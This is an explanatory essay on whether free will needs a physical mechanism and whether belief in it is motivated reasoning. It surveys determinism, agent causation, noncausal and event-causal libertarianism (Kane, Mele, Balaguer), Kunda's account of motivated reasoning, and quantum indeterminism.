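# Free will: whether it needs a physical mechanism, and whether belief in it is motivated reasoning

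## The two questions and the terms they use

Free will is the control a person needs over their actions for those actions to be up to them. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what this control is, whether people have it, and whether they could have it if earlier events determined everything that follows. The argument matters outside philosophy because people praise, blame and punish one another on the assumption that most actions are up to whoever performs them.

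The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes Ted, who sees that a football game is starting on television one Saturday afternoon, feels a bit thirsty, remembers how pleasant other Saturdays have been, and goes to the fridge for a beer. Suppose it is the last beer and his flatmate was saving it. Did Ted take it freely? And why do Ted and his flatmate both assume he did?

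Whether Ted chose freely depends on what free will is and on how his choice came about. Why people believe he did depends on what choosing feels like to them, what they have learned, and perhaps what they would like to be true. Answering one question does not settle the other, because Ted might have free will but believe in it for poor reasons, or lack it but have reached that belief honestly.

### Determinism and indeterminism

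Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. Its most famous statement comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), which grew out of a 1795 lecture. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse all this information. It would know the future as certainly as the past. He thought that astronomers, who had predicted the return of Halley's comet, gave a faint idea of such a mind, and that a molecule of air follows a course as certain as a planet's.

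Determinism, unlike Laplace's picture, is not a claim about prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power to predict its whole future, even if the laws fix that future completely. Determinism also differs from fatalism, the idea that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. If Ted had been fated to have a beer, he would have ended up with one whatever he decided. If determinism is true, he got the beer because he decided to, and the earlier state of the world fixed that decision.

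Determinism looks like a threat to free will because it traces our actions back to the distant past. If we explain Ted's trip to the fridge by the game, his thirst and his memories, we give what look like good reasons for going. But if determinism is true, the trip can also be explained by the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature, and Ted had no say in either.

Indeterminism is the view that determinism is false, so that at some moments more than one future is possible. Physicists and philosophers have not settled whether our world is deterministic. Indeterminism alone would do little to answer Ted's worry about 1900. Suppose the laws fixed everything except that, once in a thousand years, a particle popped into existence somewhere in a vast region of space. Determinism would then be false, but Ted would have as much reason to worry as before. Anyone who hopes to find freedom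 in indeterminism needs it to occur at or near the moment of choice.

### Two senses of "up to us"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes two common accounts of what makes an action up to someone. One is that the person was able to do otherwise, or at least able not to do what they did. The other is that the person was the source of the action. Many philosophers think free will requires both, though some think it consists entirely in one or the other.

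An action can come from a person who could not have done otherwise. If the front door had jammed without Ted's noticing, he could not have gone out that afternoon, but his staying in to watch the game would still have come from him. Being able to do otherwise also has to mean more than that something else might have happened. Suppose a random nerve misfire jerks Ted's arm and knocks over the beer. The arm might have stayed still, but the jerk did not come from Ted in any sense that matters, and he had no power over whether it happened.

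Philosophers often decide between accounts of free will by looking at what each implies about moral responsibility. On the most widely held view, blaming someone involves feelings such as resentment and indignation, and a readiness to rebuke the person or withdraw from them. It seems unfair to treat Ted this way unless taking the beer was up to him. The philosopher Derk Pereboom calls this sense of responsibility basic desert, meaning that a person deserves blame or praise just for having done the thing, knowing its moral status, regardless of whether blame would do any good. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that courts rely on the same idea, since they weigh consequences in sentencing but justify imprisonment largely as something the offender deserves.

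Blame can have other justifications. Thomas Hobbes, who thought free will and determinism were compatible, argued that punishment is justified partly because it deters and reforms people. That defence would still hold if nobody deserved anything in the basic sense, so a person who denies free will can still support having courts.

### The dilemma of determinism and chance

The oldest difficulty about free will is the following argument that no choice could be up to anyone, however the world works.

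1. Either the past and the laws of nature fixed Ted's choice, or they did not.
2. If they did, the choice was not up to him, because neither the past nor the laws were up to him.
3. If they did not, then with everything in Ted and around him exactly the same, he might have stayed on the sofa. Nothing about him settled which it would be, so the choice was a matter of chance, and chance is not up to him either.
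4. So the choice was not up to him.

David Hume thought that chance and necessity were the only two possibilities. In a passage quoted by Bob Doyle, a writer on the history of the problem, Hume says that it is "impossible to admit of any medium betwixt chance and an absolute necessity". Laplace similarly argued that if the will acts in one of two exactly similar situations and not in the other, its choice is an effect without a cause.

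The modern defence of step 2 is the Consequence Argument, which Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen developed in the 1960s and 1970s. They reasoned that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events before our birth. Neither of those is up to us, so our acts are not up to us. The argument depends heavily on what "Ted could have done otherwise" means. The claim is compatible with determinism if it means that Ted would have stayed on the sofa had he chosen to, but not if it means that he could have chosen differently with everything up to that moment exactly the same. Step 3 also has a weak point, the inference from "no earlier event settled it" to "nobody settled it".

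Four views about free will differ in which step they reject:

- Libertarians who believe in agent causation reject step 3, because they hold that Ted himself, and no event or state in him, can settle a choice that the past leaves open.
- Other libertarians also reject step 3, but on the ground that Ted's own reasons and efforts can cause his choice without making it inevitable, so that chance in the process does not take it out of his hands.
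- Compatibilists reject step 2, because they hold that a choice can be up to Ted even if the past fixed it, so long as it came about in the right way, for instance through his own reasoning and without compulsion.
- Free will sceptics accept the whole argument, at least for the kind of control that would make people deserve blame or praise.

Libertarianism about free will combines incompatibilism, the view that no one has free will if determinism is true, with the claim that people do have free will. It is unrelated to the political doctrine of the same name.

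These answers are old. The Stoic Chrysippus held that fate settles all our choices, but that our actions are still up to us when they come about through us. Epicurus supposed that atoms sometimes swerve from their paths. Many readers have taken the swerve as his basis for free choice, although scholars dispute this. Thomas Reid argued in 1788 that a man is free if he himself causes what he wills. Spinoza denied free will altogether and thought people could live well without believing in it.

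Compatibilism is by far the most popular of these views among professional philosophers today. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, last surveyed the profession in October and November 2020. It invited 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed the survey and 1,758 answered the question on free will. The table gives the results from PhilPapers' *Free will*, including those for a group of about a hundred departments similar to the ones surveyed in 2009.

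| Accepts or leans toward | All respondents, 2020 | Comparable departments, 2009 | Comparable departments, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compatibilism | 59.2% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Libertarianism | 18.8% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| No free will | 11.2% | 12.2% | 10.0% |

Most of the remaining respondents in 2020 were undecided, found the question too unclear, or preferred a combination of views or some other view. The question did not separate the two kinds of libertarianism or ask compatibilists whether people actually have free will. Strictly, compatibilism claims only that people could have free will even if determinism is true. Less than a quarter of those invited took part, and most who did work in the English-speaking analytic tradition, so the figures are a rough guide. People outside the profession are harder to sort, since one person often has conflicting intuitions, according to the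 philosopher Joshua Knobe (reported in Weinberg 2026, *Where Intuitions Conflict*).

### What "without a physical mechanism" can mean

A physical mechanism is a step-by-step account of the physical parts and processes that produce an outcome. For Ted's choice, it would run from light and sound reaching his eyes and ears, through activity in his brain, to the muscles that lifted him off the sofa. Someone who says Ted chose freely without a physical mechanism could mean any of three things.

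**The choice has no sufficient physical cause.** Nothing physical that happened beforehand was enough to make Ted choose as he did. This alone need not conflict with physics, because an atom that decays at random has no sufficient physical cause either. Causal closure is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, or has its chances fixed by physical causes. It would be false if physical causes gave Ted a 70 per cent chance of getting up and he, as a person, could raise or lower that chance.

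**The choice has a sufficient physical cause, but the right explanation cites Ted and his reasons.** On this reading, a complete account of his neurons exists, but it is the wrong answer when his flatmate asks, "Why did you take my beer?" The right answer includes Ted's thirst and whether he knew whose beer it was. This is a claim about explanation, and it is consistent with causal closure and determinism.

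**There is a mechanism, but nobody knows it yet.** For example, farmers bred cattle for useful traits long before anyone knew about genes, and they were right that calves take after their parents.

Confusing these claims leads to bad arguments on both sides. If neuroscientists one day traced every step from the television to the fridge and found that each was enough to produce the next, anyone who had said that the choice had no sufficient physical cause would be wrong about Ted. Someone who had said only that the mechanism was unknown would now know it, and someone who explains the choice by Ted's reasons could still do so. The fact that nobody can yet describe the mechanism of a free choice shows neither that there is no mechanism nor that there are no free choices.

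### Motivated reasoning and simple error

The other question, why people believe in free will, involves the psychological term "motivated reasoning". It means reasoning shaped by what one wants to be true. The standard account is Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion, whatever it may be, from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion, which Kunda called a directional goal. Both affect how people think, but people who accuse someone of motivated reasoning usually mean the directional kind.

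In Kunda's account, a directional goal works through ordinary thinking. A student who wants to believe she will do well may remember more of her successes than of her failures, and then build a theory about why someone with her personality is bound to succeed. Each step seems reasonable to her. She does not notice that she has searched only part of her memory, or that with a different wish she might have made a good case for the opposite conclusion. But people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and strong arguments often force them to accept conclusions they do not want.

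Simple error involves no such wish. People can go wrong because they are in a hurry, lack information, or reason correctly from a false belief. Many hasty errors shrink when people have more reason to be right. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and people under time pressure relied on them more. But being careful doesn't correct every error, because someone who knows no better method will only apply a bad one more thoroughly.

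Laplace explained the belief in undetermined choice as a simple error. He called it "an illusion of the mind" that arises when people lose sight of the hidden motives behind a trivial choice and conclude that there were none. His explanation doesn't involve anyone wanting the belief to be true. A motivated explanation would start with such a desire, for example in the flatmate, who is angry and would like Ted to deserve the anger, or in Ted, who likes to think that his achievements are to his credit.

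Motivated reasoning is hard to distinguish by experiment from sensible reasoning based on prior expectations. In the 1970s critics argued that such expectations could equally explain every apparent case of motivated reasoning, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a recent revival of the dispute. Some researchers say that studies of motivated reasoning have not controlled well enough for background beliefs, and one, Alexander Coppock, has suggested that each side can explain all the evidence. Others maintain that motives explain the full range of findings better. To show that people believe in free will because they want to, an experimenter therefore has to change what people want without changing what they have reason to think.

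## Free choice without a physical mechanism

Some libertarians hold that a free choice needs no physical mechanism. If Ted freely decided to fetch a beer, they think, his decision had no sufficient physical cause, and either Ted himself caused it or nothing did.

They object to a complete mechanism because it seems to leave Ted with nothing to do. In the usual philosophical account of action, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention moves the body. The philosopher David Velleman complained in 1992 that the person then "serves merely as the arena for these events". Randolph Clarke's *Free Will, Agent Causation, and "Disappearing Agents"* explains that Velleman's solution was to add one more state, a desire to act in accordance with reasons, which plays the role we attribute to the person. To these libertarians, that desire would only be one more thing happening in Ted.

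### Causation by a person

Their best-known alternative is agent causation, in which the person causes the choice, rather than any event or state in the person. Thomas Reid, its main early defender, thought people were better examples of causes than anything in physics. Robert Pasnau's *Who killed the causality of things?* quotes a 1785 letter in which Reid imagines a body that is pushed and passes the force on to a second body, and so on. None of these bodies started the motion, so Reid thought that if we trace it back, we must come to a being that had in itself the power to begin motion.

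We never observe such a power in nature, where we see only one change following another, but Reid thought we know it in ourselves. He concluded that probably only beings with some understanding and will are real causes, though he admitted he had not proved it. In his view, physicists could still speak of causes, as long as they meant only that one kind of event regularly follows another. Anyone who agrees with Reid will think it a mistake to demand a mechanism for free choice, because the parts of a mechanism only pass on changes they did not begin.

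The modern argument for agent causation comes from a lecture by the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1964), *Human Freedom and the Self*. One man shoots another. If he is responsible, there was a moment when he could have either fired or refrained, so nothing outside his control can have made him fire. He could not have refrained if someone had forced his finger onto the trigger or hypnotised him. Chisholm thinks the same is true if the man's own beliefs and desires made him fire, unless he had earlier been able to choose them. Otherwise, a weak-willed man who gives in to a flood of desire is no more responsible than a badly built dam that gives way to a flood of water. But if nothing at all caused the shot, nobody is responsible either. Chisholm concludes that the man himself, and not another event, caused at least one of the events in the act.

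Most of the act still has an ordinary physical mechanism. The finger moved because muscles contracted, and the muscles contracted because of events in the brain. The man caused an event somewhere in this series, presumably in the brain, that no other event caused.

One might object that people don't do anything to their brains, and may not even know they have one. Chisholm replies that we make many things happen without doing them in that sense. Someone who picks up a stick moves air particles and takes the weight off some blades of grass without knowing it, and may make something happen in his brain in the same way.

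A harder question is how an event that the man caused differs from one that simply happened, given that he did nothing else to bring it about. Chisholm answered that the difference is just that the man caused it, and that everyone who believes in causation has to say something similar. If we ask how causing an event differs from merely coming before it, we can only repeat that the earlier event caused the later one.

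This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that causation by events needs no explaining. But with events we can check whether one kind regularly follows another. Chisholm gives up that check for people, since he holds that a person's desires, beliefs and circumstances don't imply what they will set out to do. He relies instead on Reid's suggestion that we get the idea of a cause from experiencing our own power, which is only as reliable as that experience.

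Chisholm concluded that "each of us, when we act, is a prime mover unmoved", a privilege some would reserve for God. Timothy O'Connor, the leading recent defender of agent causation, prefers "not wholly moved movers" in *Agent causation*, a phrase that leaves room for other influences. Chisholm and Richard Taylor, who together revived the theory in the late 1950s and 1960s, both later abandoned it, according to a dissertation also called *Agent Causation*.

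### How reasons come into it

If Ted alone caused his decision, it is not obvious what we mean by saying he got up because he was thirsty. Chisholm took from Leibniz the idea that a desire can incline a person without necessitating the choice. His example is an official who would never ask for a bribe but could not bring himself to stop someone from leaving $10,000 behind his garage. The desire inclines him without necessitating his choice because he can resist seeking the money but can't resist letting it come. This describes the limits of the official's self-control, but it doesn't tell us which desire a person acted on when several were present and all the options were open.

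The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* judges O'Connor's answer the most sophisticated. On his view, Ted's decision consists in Ted causing himself to have an intention. His thirst can explain the decision without having caused anything, provided that he was already thirsty, he believed that a beer would help, and the intention he caused was to get a beer now in order to quench that thirst.

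The encyclopedia compares this with a flash of lightning that starts a brush fire after a drought. If we say that the flash caused a fire because the brush was dry, we mean that the dryness helped cause the fire. O'Connor's explanation instead rests on a feature of the result, what the new intention is aimed at, and we don't explain other complex events that way. People also decide for many reasons at once, and the content of the intention is unlikely to include them all.

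O'Connor allows that reasons can affect how likely a person is to cause a particular choice. Christopher Evan Franklin's *If Anyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist, Then Everyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist* gives the example of Jones, a school-leaver choosing between Yale and Harvard, whose motives make it 70 per cent likely that he will cause a decision for Yale. Franklin sees no reason why Jones's motives could not make it 100 per cent likely. In that case a person could cause his own choices in a deterministic world, and compatibilists could believe in agent causation too.

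O'Connor denies that anything could cause a person to cause an intention. Lighting a fuse can cause the gas from a stick of dynamite to scatter rocks, but only by causing the first event in that process, the release of the gas. When Jones causes an intention, he argues, the first item is Jones, and a person is not the kind of thing that can be an effect. Franklin replies that this rules out only one way of causing a person to cause an intention. Samuel Murray, in *O'Connor's argument for indeterminism*, also thinks that O'Connor assumes what he needs to prove. If they are right, agent causation does not by itself stop the past from settling what people do, and a libertarian needs some other argument that the past does not settle it.

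Clarke worked out a version in which the agent's reasons also cause the decision. Suppose Leo is deciding whether to tell the truth or lie. He recognises reasons for each and intends to make up his mind now. There is some chance that recognising the reasons for honesty will cause him to decide to tell the truth, and some chance that recognising the reasons for lying will cause him to decide to lie. Nothing beforehand settles which will happen. Many other libertarians would describe the situation in the same way, and so far Leo has no special role in it. Clarke then supposes that, by a law of nature, neither set of reasons will produce its decision in these circumstances unless Leo himself causes that decision. So if Leo decides to tell the truth, both he and his recognition of the reasons for honesty cause the decision.

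On this account, Leo told the truth because of his reasons in much the same sense that the brush burned because it was dry. Both options were open to him, and the decision literally began with him.

Leo's own contribution is less clear. Suppose the chances were 60 per cent for honesty and 40 per cent for lying. Clarke's account does not require Leo to change those chances, so in a hundred cases exactly like this one we should expect about sixty honest answers, just as we would if his reasons alone caused his decisions. Derk Pereboom, a free will sceptic, thinks that an agent-cause would have to be exempt from the laws of nature, including laws that fix only probabilities. Clarke has found no good argument for that. But he thinks agent causation leaves open whether Leo causes one decision rather than the other just by luck, an objection that other libertarians also face. Clarke set out the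 combined view without endorsing it, and Franklin reports that in 2003 he concluded, without much confidence, that agent causation is impossible.

### Choices that nothing causes

Noncausal libertarians think that a free choice doesn't need a cause, not even the person making it. Philosophers used to assume that all causation was deterministic, which implied that an undetermined choice had to be uncaused. That reason for the view disappeared in the twentieth century, when the idea of probabilistic causes became popular. But Carl Ginet still argues that if earlier events cause a choice only with some probability, then chance, rather than the person, determines whether it happens.

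If a choice has no cause, something else must distinguish it from a twitch. Ginet says it is the feeling a person has when she acts, that it is as if she is directly making the event happen. He stresses the "as if" because he denies that people really are agent-causes. Hugh McCann says instead that a decision is spontaneous and by its own nature intentional, and that we cannot analyse this activeness into anything simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for both views. An experimenter might stimulate someone's brain and produce an event with the right feeling, or the right intentional character, when that person had no relevant desire. The event would hardly be something she did. Ginet accepts that stimulation could produce the feeling.

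Stewart Goetz, in an essay on the website of the Independent Institute, an American research organisation, does not rely on the feeling at all. He says that thinking for a long time about free will may make him tired, but the thinking has no feel of its own. He distinguishes powers, which a person exercises, from liabilities, such as the liability to come to believe something. In his view, choosing is exercising a power, and nothing can cause it, because whatever a cause produces merely happens to its subject. By definition, then, an experimenter could not produce a choice by stimulation. But if stimulation produced something that seemed just like a choice, the person who had it could not tell that it wasn't one. This is a difficulty for Goetz because he relies on people being directly aware of their choosing.

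Noncausal accounts also have to explain what makes something a person's reason for acting. In Ginet's example, a woman has left her glasses in a friend's room, where he is asleep. She wants the glasses. She would also like his company, so part of her wants to wake him, although she knows he needs the sleep. She goes in, believing that this will help satisfy both desires. A noncausal account has to explain what would make it true that she went in for the glasses and not for the company.

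Ginet says that she went in for the glasses if she had wanted them beforehand and, as she went in, remembered that desire and intended her going in to satisfy it. She did not go in for the company if she had no such intention about waking him. We can test this by asking whether she would think her plan had partly failed if he slept on. If she would not, she did not intend to wake him.

But suppose all this is true of her, and yet her desire for company got her through the door while her desire for the glasses did nothing. Many philosophers would say she went in for the company, whatever she had in mind about the glasses. Her intention also needs explaining, since she presumably formed it for a reason. If a further intention is needed to connect her to that reason, then that intention needs another, and so on without end. McCann avoids the extra intention by putting the purpose inside the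 decision, so that what she decides is to go in for the sake of getting her glasses. He then faces O'Connor's problem with decisions that rest on many considerations.

Goetz's solution is to stop looking for a connection. He describes an executioner, Smith, whose duty is to put to death the man who murdered Smith's wife. Smith also wants revenge. Goetz says that if Smith acted from duty, then duty was the end for which he chose, and this is as objective a fact as the fact that one event caused another. It may be objective, but people are sometimes wrong about their own motives. If Smith sincerely says he acted from duty when he acted from revenge, a causal theorist can explain his mistake by pointing out that the desire for revenge moved him. Goetz can say only that revenge was the end for which Smith chose. The combined view deals with the glasses more easily. They were the woman's reason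 if she and her desire for them together caused her to go in.

The view that a free act must have no causes at all is even harder to defend. In the encyclopedia's example, Tony goes out for chocolate cake because his wife asked him to. If she hadn't asked, he wouldn't have gone, and if she had asked for carrot cake, he would have bought that. Her request looks like a cause, though it may not have made his going inevitable. Much of what we do is like this, so on this view we would seldom act freely.

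### A soul that acts on the brain

Agent causation does not require a soul, and Franklin calls the assumption that it does a common misunderstanding. A person could be a physical thing with a power that none of its parts has. According to Andrei Buckareff's review, *Timothy O'Connor, Persons & Causes*, O'Connor defends a view of this sort. O'Connor holds that our active powers are emergent, meaning that they arise in a complex being but are more than the sum of what its parts can do.

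Richard Swinburne (2014), in *Précis of Mind, Brain, and Free Will*, argues that people have souls. He defines a mental event, such as a pain or an intention, as one that the person who has it can know about in a way nobody else can, and infers that purely mental events are not brain events. He then argues that each of us could exist without a body. He thinks that what we can coherently suppose about ourselves is possible, because each of us knows what it takes to be the person we are. People in the eighteenth century, by contrast, could talk about water without knowing what it essentially is, so what they could imagine about it was a poor guide to what was possible. Swinburne concludes that if I can coherently suppose that I exist without a body, then I could exist without one, and the essential part of me is my soul, not my body.

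Swinburne holds that when a person acts intentionally, the person causes an event in the brain. He adds no process in between, because having an intention while acting just is exercising this causal power. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever show that something always causes us to use this power as we do. Any laws connecting minds and brains would be so complicated that we could hardly collect enough evidence to establish or refute them. He also holds that we should believe things are as they seem unless we have evidence to the contrary. Since it seems to us that we move our bodies without anything fully causing us to, he concludes that we should believe that we do.

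A materialist can answer that we may use the word "I" without knowing what we are, as eighteenth-century speakers used "water" without knowing what it was. The argument from complicated laws also supports neither side, because if nobody could establish such laws, nobody could show that there are none. The case then rests entirely on how choosing seems to us. Freedom also depends less on the soul than one might expect. In *Varieties of Libertarian Free Will* Swinburne allows that we would have one kind of free will even if our desires, beliefs and intentions were brain states, provided that the physical laws connecting them were only probabilistic.

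John Searle, quoted by Goetz, complained that libertarian freedom seems to need a self inside the body that can make molecules "swerve from their paths". Goetz replies that philosophers like Searle, who think mental states depend on brain states, cannot explain that dependence either. Whether physics forbids a self from moving molecules in this way depends on causal closure and the conservation of energy.

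### People, solvents and electrons

Critics of agent causation accept that things are causes in the everyday sense, as when water dissolves sugar or the sun burns skin. Most philosophers take such remarks as shorthand for causation by events, such as light reaching the skin. Agent causalists say that "Leo caused his decision" is not shorthand, and many critics find this unintelligible. The philosopher Hilary Bok, quoted in Nathaniel Baron-Schmitt's *Thing Causation*, compared it to hearing that someone is the sister of an event. We know what a sister is, but we don't understand that claim, even if we are told that the relation is exactly the usual one. C. D. Broad had earlier objected that if Leo existed all afternoon, his existence cannot explain why he made a decision at ten past three.

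Baron-Schmitt replies that all causes are things. When a bomb goes off and a building falls down, the bomb causes the collapse by exploding. The explosion counts as a cause only because it is something the bomb did. On this view, saying that an event caused something is shorthand for saying that a thing caused it by doing something. This also answers Broad's argument, since the building collapses when it does because that is when the bomb explodes. Chisholm could not give this answer about his gunman, who causes an event in his brain without doing anything else to bring it about. But Broad's argument works at most against causes that determine their effects, and libertarians don't think a free person is that kind of cause.

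For most of the history of philosophy, philosophers took causes to be things rather than events. Pasnau blames Reid for the change. Reid taught that physics deals only with events that follow one another, and he expected readers to see that the real causes must be minds. They accepted his account of physics but not his view that minds are the real causes. Some recent philosophers, including John Hyman, hold that causation by things and causation by events depend on each other and that neither is more basic.

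If every cause is a thing, then it is not strange that Leo causes his decision. But an electron is also a thing, and it may sometimes do what nothing beforehand determined. It would then be an undetermined source of what it does, as Leo is, yet nobody holds electrons responsible. Baron-Schmitt accepts that causing something cannot be enough for freedom, since someone who trips and falls on you causes you to fall over but does not do so freely. Alexander Pruss (2013), in *Substance causation, agent causation and time*, similarly observes that a follower of Aristotle will readily agree that we cause our free actions, but that agent causalists usually want more from the idea.

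Unlike an electron, Leo acts for a purpose. He can weigh honesty against convenience and decide on the basis of either. This difference is important, but compatibilists and other libertarians rely on it too, and they don't need Leo to be a cause in addition to the events in him.

Agent causalists could say instead that only people, or only creatures with purposes, are basic causes. That would restore Leo's special role but make him an exception to how the rest of nature works. Clarke thinks it is reasonable to presume against such exceptions unless there is a strong argument for them. The most defensible position may be that things cause effects throughout nature, and that Leo has a rare power of this ordinary kind, the power to settle an open question for a reason. His freedom then depends on what that power is, and saying that he caused his decision does not explain the power.

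### Free will as a mystery

Peter van Inwagen believes in free will without claiming to understand it. He defends the Consequence Argument and so thinks free will is impossible if determinism is true. He also thinks there is a strong argument that nobody could control an undetermined choice, and he does not believe that agent causation answers it. A person might have caused the opposite decision with everything beforehand exactly the same, and calling them the cause does not explain how it was up to them which decision they caused. But van Inwagen is sure that people have free will, partly because he is sure that they are sometimes responsible for what they do. He concludes that the argument about undetermined choices must contain a mistake that nobody has found.

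This is a deeper ignorance than the cattle farmers had about genes, since they had no argument that calves could not resemble their parents. A better comparison is Zeno's paradoxes, which seem to prove that nothing can move. People who could find no flaw in them were still right to believe that arrows fly, because they were more certain of that than of any step in Zeno's reasoning. Van Inwagen's position is reasonable if we can be as certain that people choose freely as that arrows fly. A sceptic will say that we can see arrows fly, but nobody has ever seen that a choice could have gone the other way.

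## Free choice through chance in the brain

Many libertarians think that a free choice has a physical mechanism that involves chance. On their view, Ted's thirst and his thoughts about the beer caused his decision through ordinary events in his brain, but those events did not make it inevitable. Philosophers call these theories event-causal because the causes are events in the person, rather than simply the person, as in agent causation. These theories require the right sort of chance in the brain, and only scientists can find out whether it is there. Their defenders also have to explain how a choice that depended on chance could be up to Ted.

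### Kane's self-forming choices

Robert Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, sets out the best-known theory of this kind. It starts from a demand for what he calls ultimate responsibility. If a person's character was enough to produce an action, he is ultimately responsible for the action only if he is partly responsible for his character. If Ted was so selfish that he was bound to take the last beer, he is ultimately responsible for taking it only if he did something earlier that helped make him selfish. If his character at that time was enough to produce that earlier action, he must have helped form that character too, and so on back to before he was born. The regress stops only if some of his choices had no sufficient cause. Kane calls these choices self-forming actions.

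Other free actions can be inevitable. An honest woman might be unable to accept a bribe, but she would refuse it freely if undetermined choices earlier in her life had helped make her honest.

Self-forming actions happen when someone is torn. Kane's example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. Her choice comes about as follows:

1. She wants to stop and get help, because she thinks it right. She also wants to go on, because she is ambitious.
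2. The conflict stirs up her brain so much that tiny undetermined events in single neurons can affect what happens next.
3. Two connected networks of neurons are at work, one on her reasons for helping and the other on her reasons for going on. She is therefore making two efforts at once, one towards each choice, and each network produces noise that hinders the other.
4. One network overcomes the noise and reaches the level of activity that amounts to a choice. Nothing beforehand settled which network it would be.
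5. If she stops, her effort to choose to help has succeeded. If she goes on, her effort to choose her career has succeeded. Either way she has done something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts as her own.

Chance interferes with her efforts, but the choice is still hers. Kane compares her to a man who tries to smash his wife's glass table during an argument. Undetermined events in the nerves of his arm leave it open until impact whether the table will break. If it breaks, he can't reasonably blame chance.

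But we blame this man because he freely tried to break the table. For the businesswoman's case to be similar, her efforts must also be free, and Kane has to explain why they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we are responsible for such efforts partly because they come from a character that our earlier free choices helped to form. That can't be true of the efforts behind a child's first self-forming choice. Critics also doubt that anyone can try to make a particular choice, rather than just try to make up her mind, and they think it is irrational to try to make two choices that exclude each other.

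Kane has since given up the claim that the efforts happen at the same time. Kane (2021), in *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism*, borrows van Inwagen's example of John, who is thinking of stealing from a church poor box. John badly needs money and nobody is around, but he knows that the money goes to people who may need it more than he does. At some point his reasons incline him to steal, and he makes an effort to choose to do so. His moral qualms produce the noise that may defeat this effort. If it succeeds, he has chosen to steal. If it fails, he has not yet chosen either way, so he goes on thinking and may later make an effort in either direction. John never attempts two incompatible things at once, so this version avoids the charge of irrationality, but Kane still has to explain why John's effort was free.

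### Chance before judgement

Alternatively, chance could come in at an earlier stage. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, suggested in 1978 that chance might affect which considerations occur to someone, who would then weigh them and decide in the ordinary way. Such theories are called two-stage models. Suppose it is a matter of chance whether Ted remembers that his flatmate was saving the last beer. If he remembers, he judges that he should leave it and does so, but if he doesn't, he takes it. Given what was in his mind, his judgement and decision may have been inevitable.

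Alfred Mele worked out a model like this in detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he limits chance to beliefs whose coming to mind a person wouldn't control even if determinism were true. Ted doesn't choose what he is reminded of in any case, so he loses little or no control if chance affects it. He gains what Mele calls ultimate control, which means that nothing outside him was enough to produce the decision at any time before he made it.

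It is less clear why this should satisfy someone who thinks determinism rules out free will. Once Ted fails to remember his flatmate's claim, he is bound to take the beer, and it wasn't up to him whether he remembered. If a determined choice isn't up to Ted because its causes weren't, this choice isn't up to him either. Laura Ekstrom once defended a similar model, in which chance affected how people form their preferences, but she later criticised it and placed the chance in the decision itself. This isn't a problem for Dennett, who never thought freedom requires determinism to be false.

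Mark Balaguer also puts the chance at the moment of decision, but his theory doesn't involve Kane's efforts. It is about torn decisions, in which a person has several options that seem about equally good and decides while still feeling torn. Dwayne Moore's *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* describes and criticises the theory. For example, Pablo is torn between going to a bar and staying at home, and chooses to stay at home. Balaguer counts the choice as free if Pablo made it and earlier events had not settled it.

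One could object that quantum events in Pablo's brain, not Pablo, settled which option he chose. Balaguer replies that Pablo's conscious decision is identical to those events, so if they settled the choice, his decision did.

In *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem* (2010), Balaguer argues that philosophers can say what a free torn decision would be like, but they can't tell by reasoning alone whether earlier events settle the torn decisions people actually make.

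### Whether the brain leaves room for chance

Quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller things, is the main reason for doubting determinism. In the textbook version, a mathematical object called the wave function completely describes a physical system. The wave function changes smoothly and deterministically until somebody measures the system, then jumps at random to one of several states. The theory gives only the probability of each. If this version is right, even Laplace's imaginary intelligence could not have predicted the result of a measurement.

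Quantum mechanics also has deterministic versions. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (Allori and Bricmont, 2025) defends one that Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm revived in 1952. In this theory, particles always have exact positions, and the wave function governs how they move and never jumps. We can't predict where a particle will go because any instrument we might use to find its exact starting position is subject to the same uncertainty. If the starting positions follow a certain statistical pattern, the theory makes the same predictions as textbook quantum mechanics. Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory is also deterministic, and in it every possible result occurs in a separate branch of reality.

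Potter, Ellis and Mitchell nevertheless argue in *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) that physics gives no good support to determinism of any kind. They object that the many-worlds theory does not explain why we see only one result. They also say that Bell's theorem, a 1964 result that experiments have repeatedly borne out, seems to rule out hidden factors that would settle quantum events. This is too strong, because the theorem rules out hidden factors only on certain assumptions, chiefly that what happens to one particle can't depend instantly on what someone does to a distant one. De Broglie and Bohm's deterministic theory drops this assumption, since the velocity of each particle depends on the positions of all the others. Physicists may have reasons to dislike the theory, but no experiment has refuted it, so experiments have not shown whether the world is deterministic.

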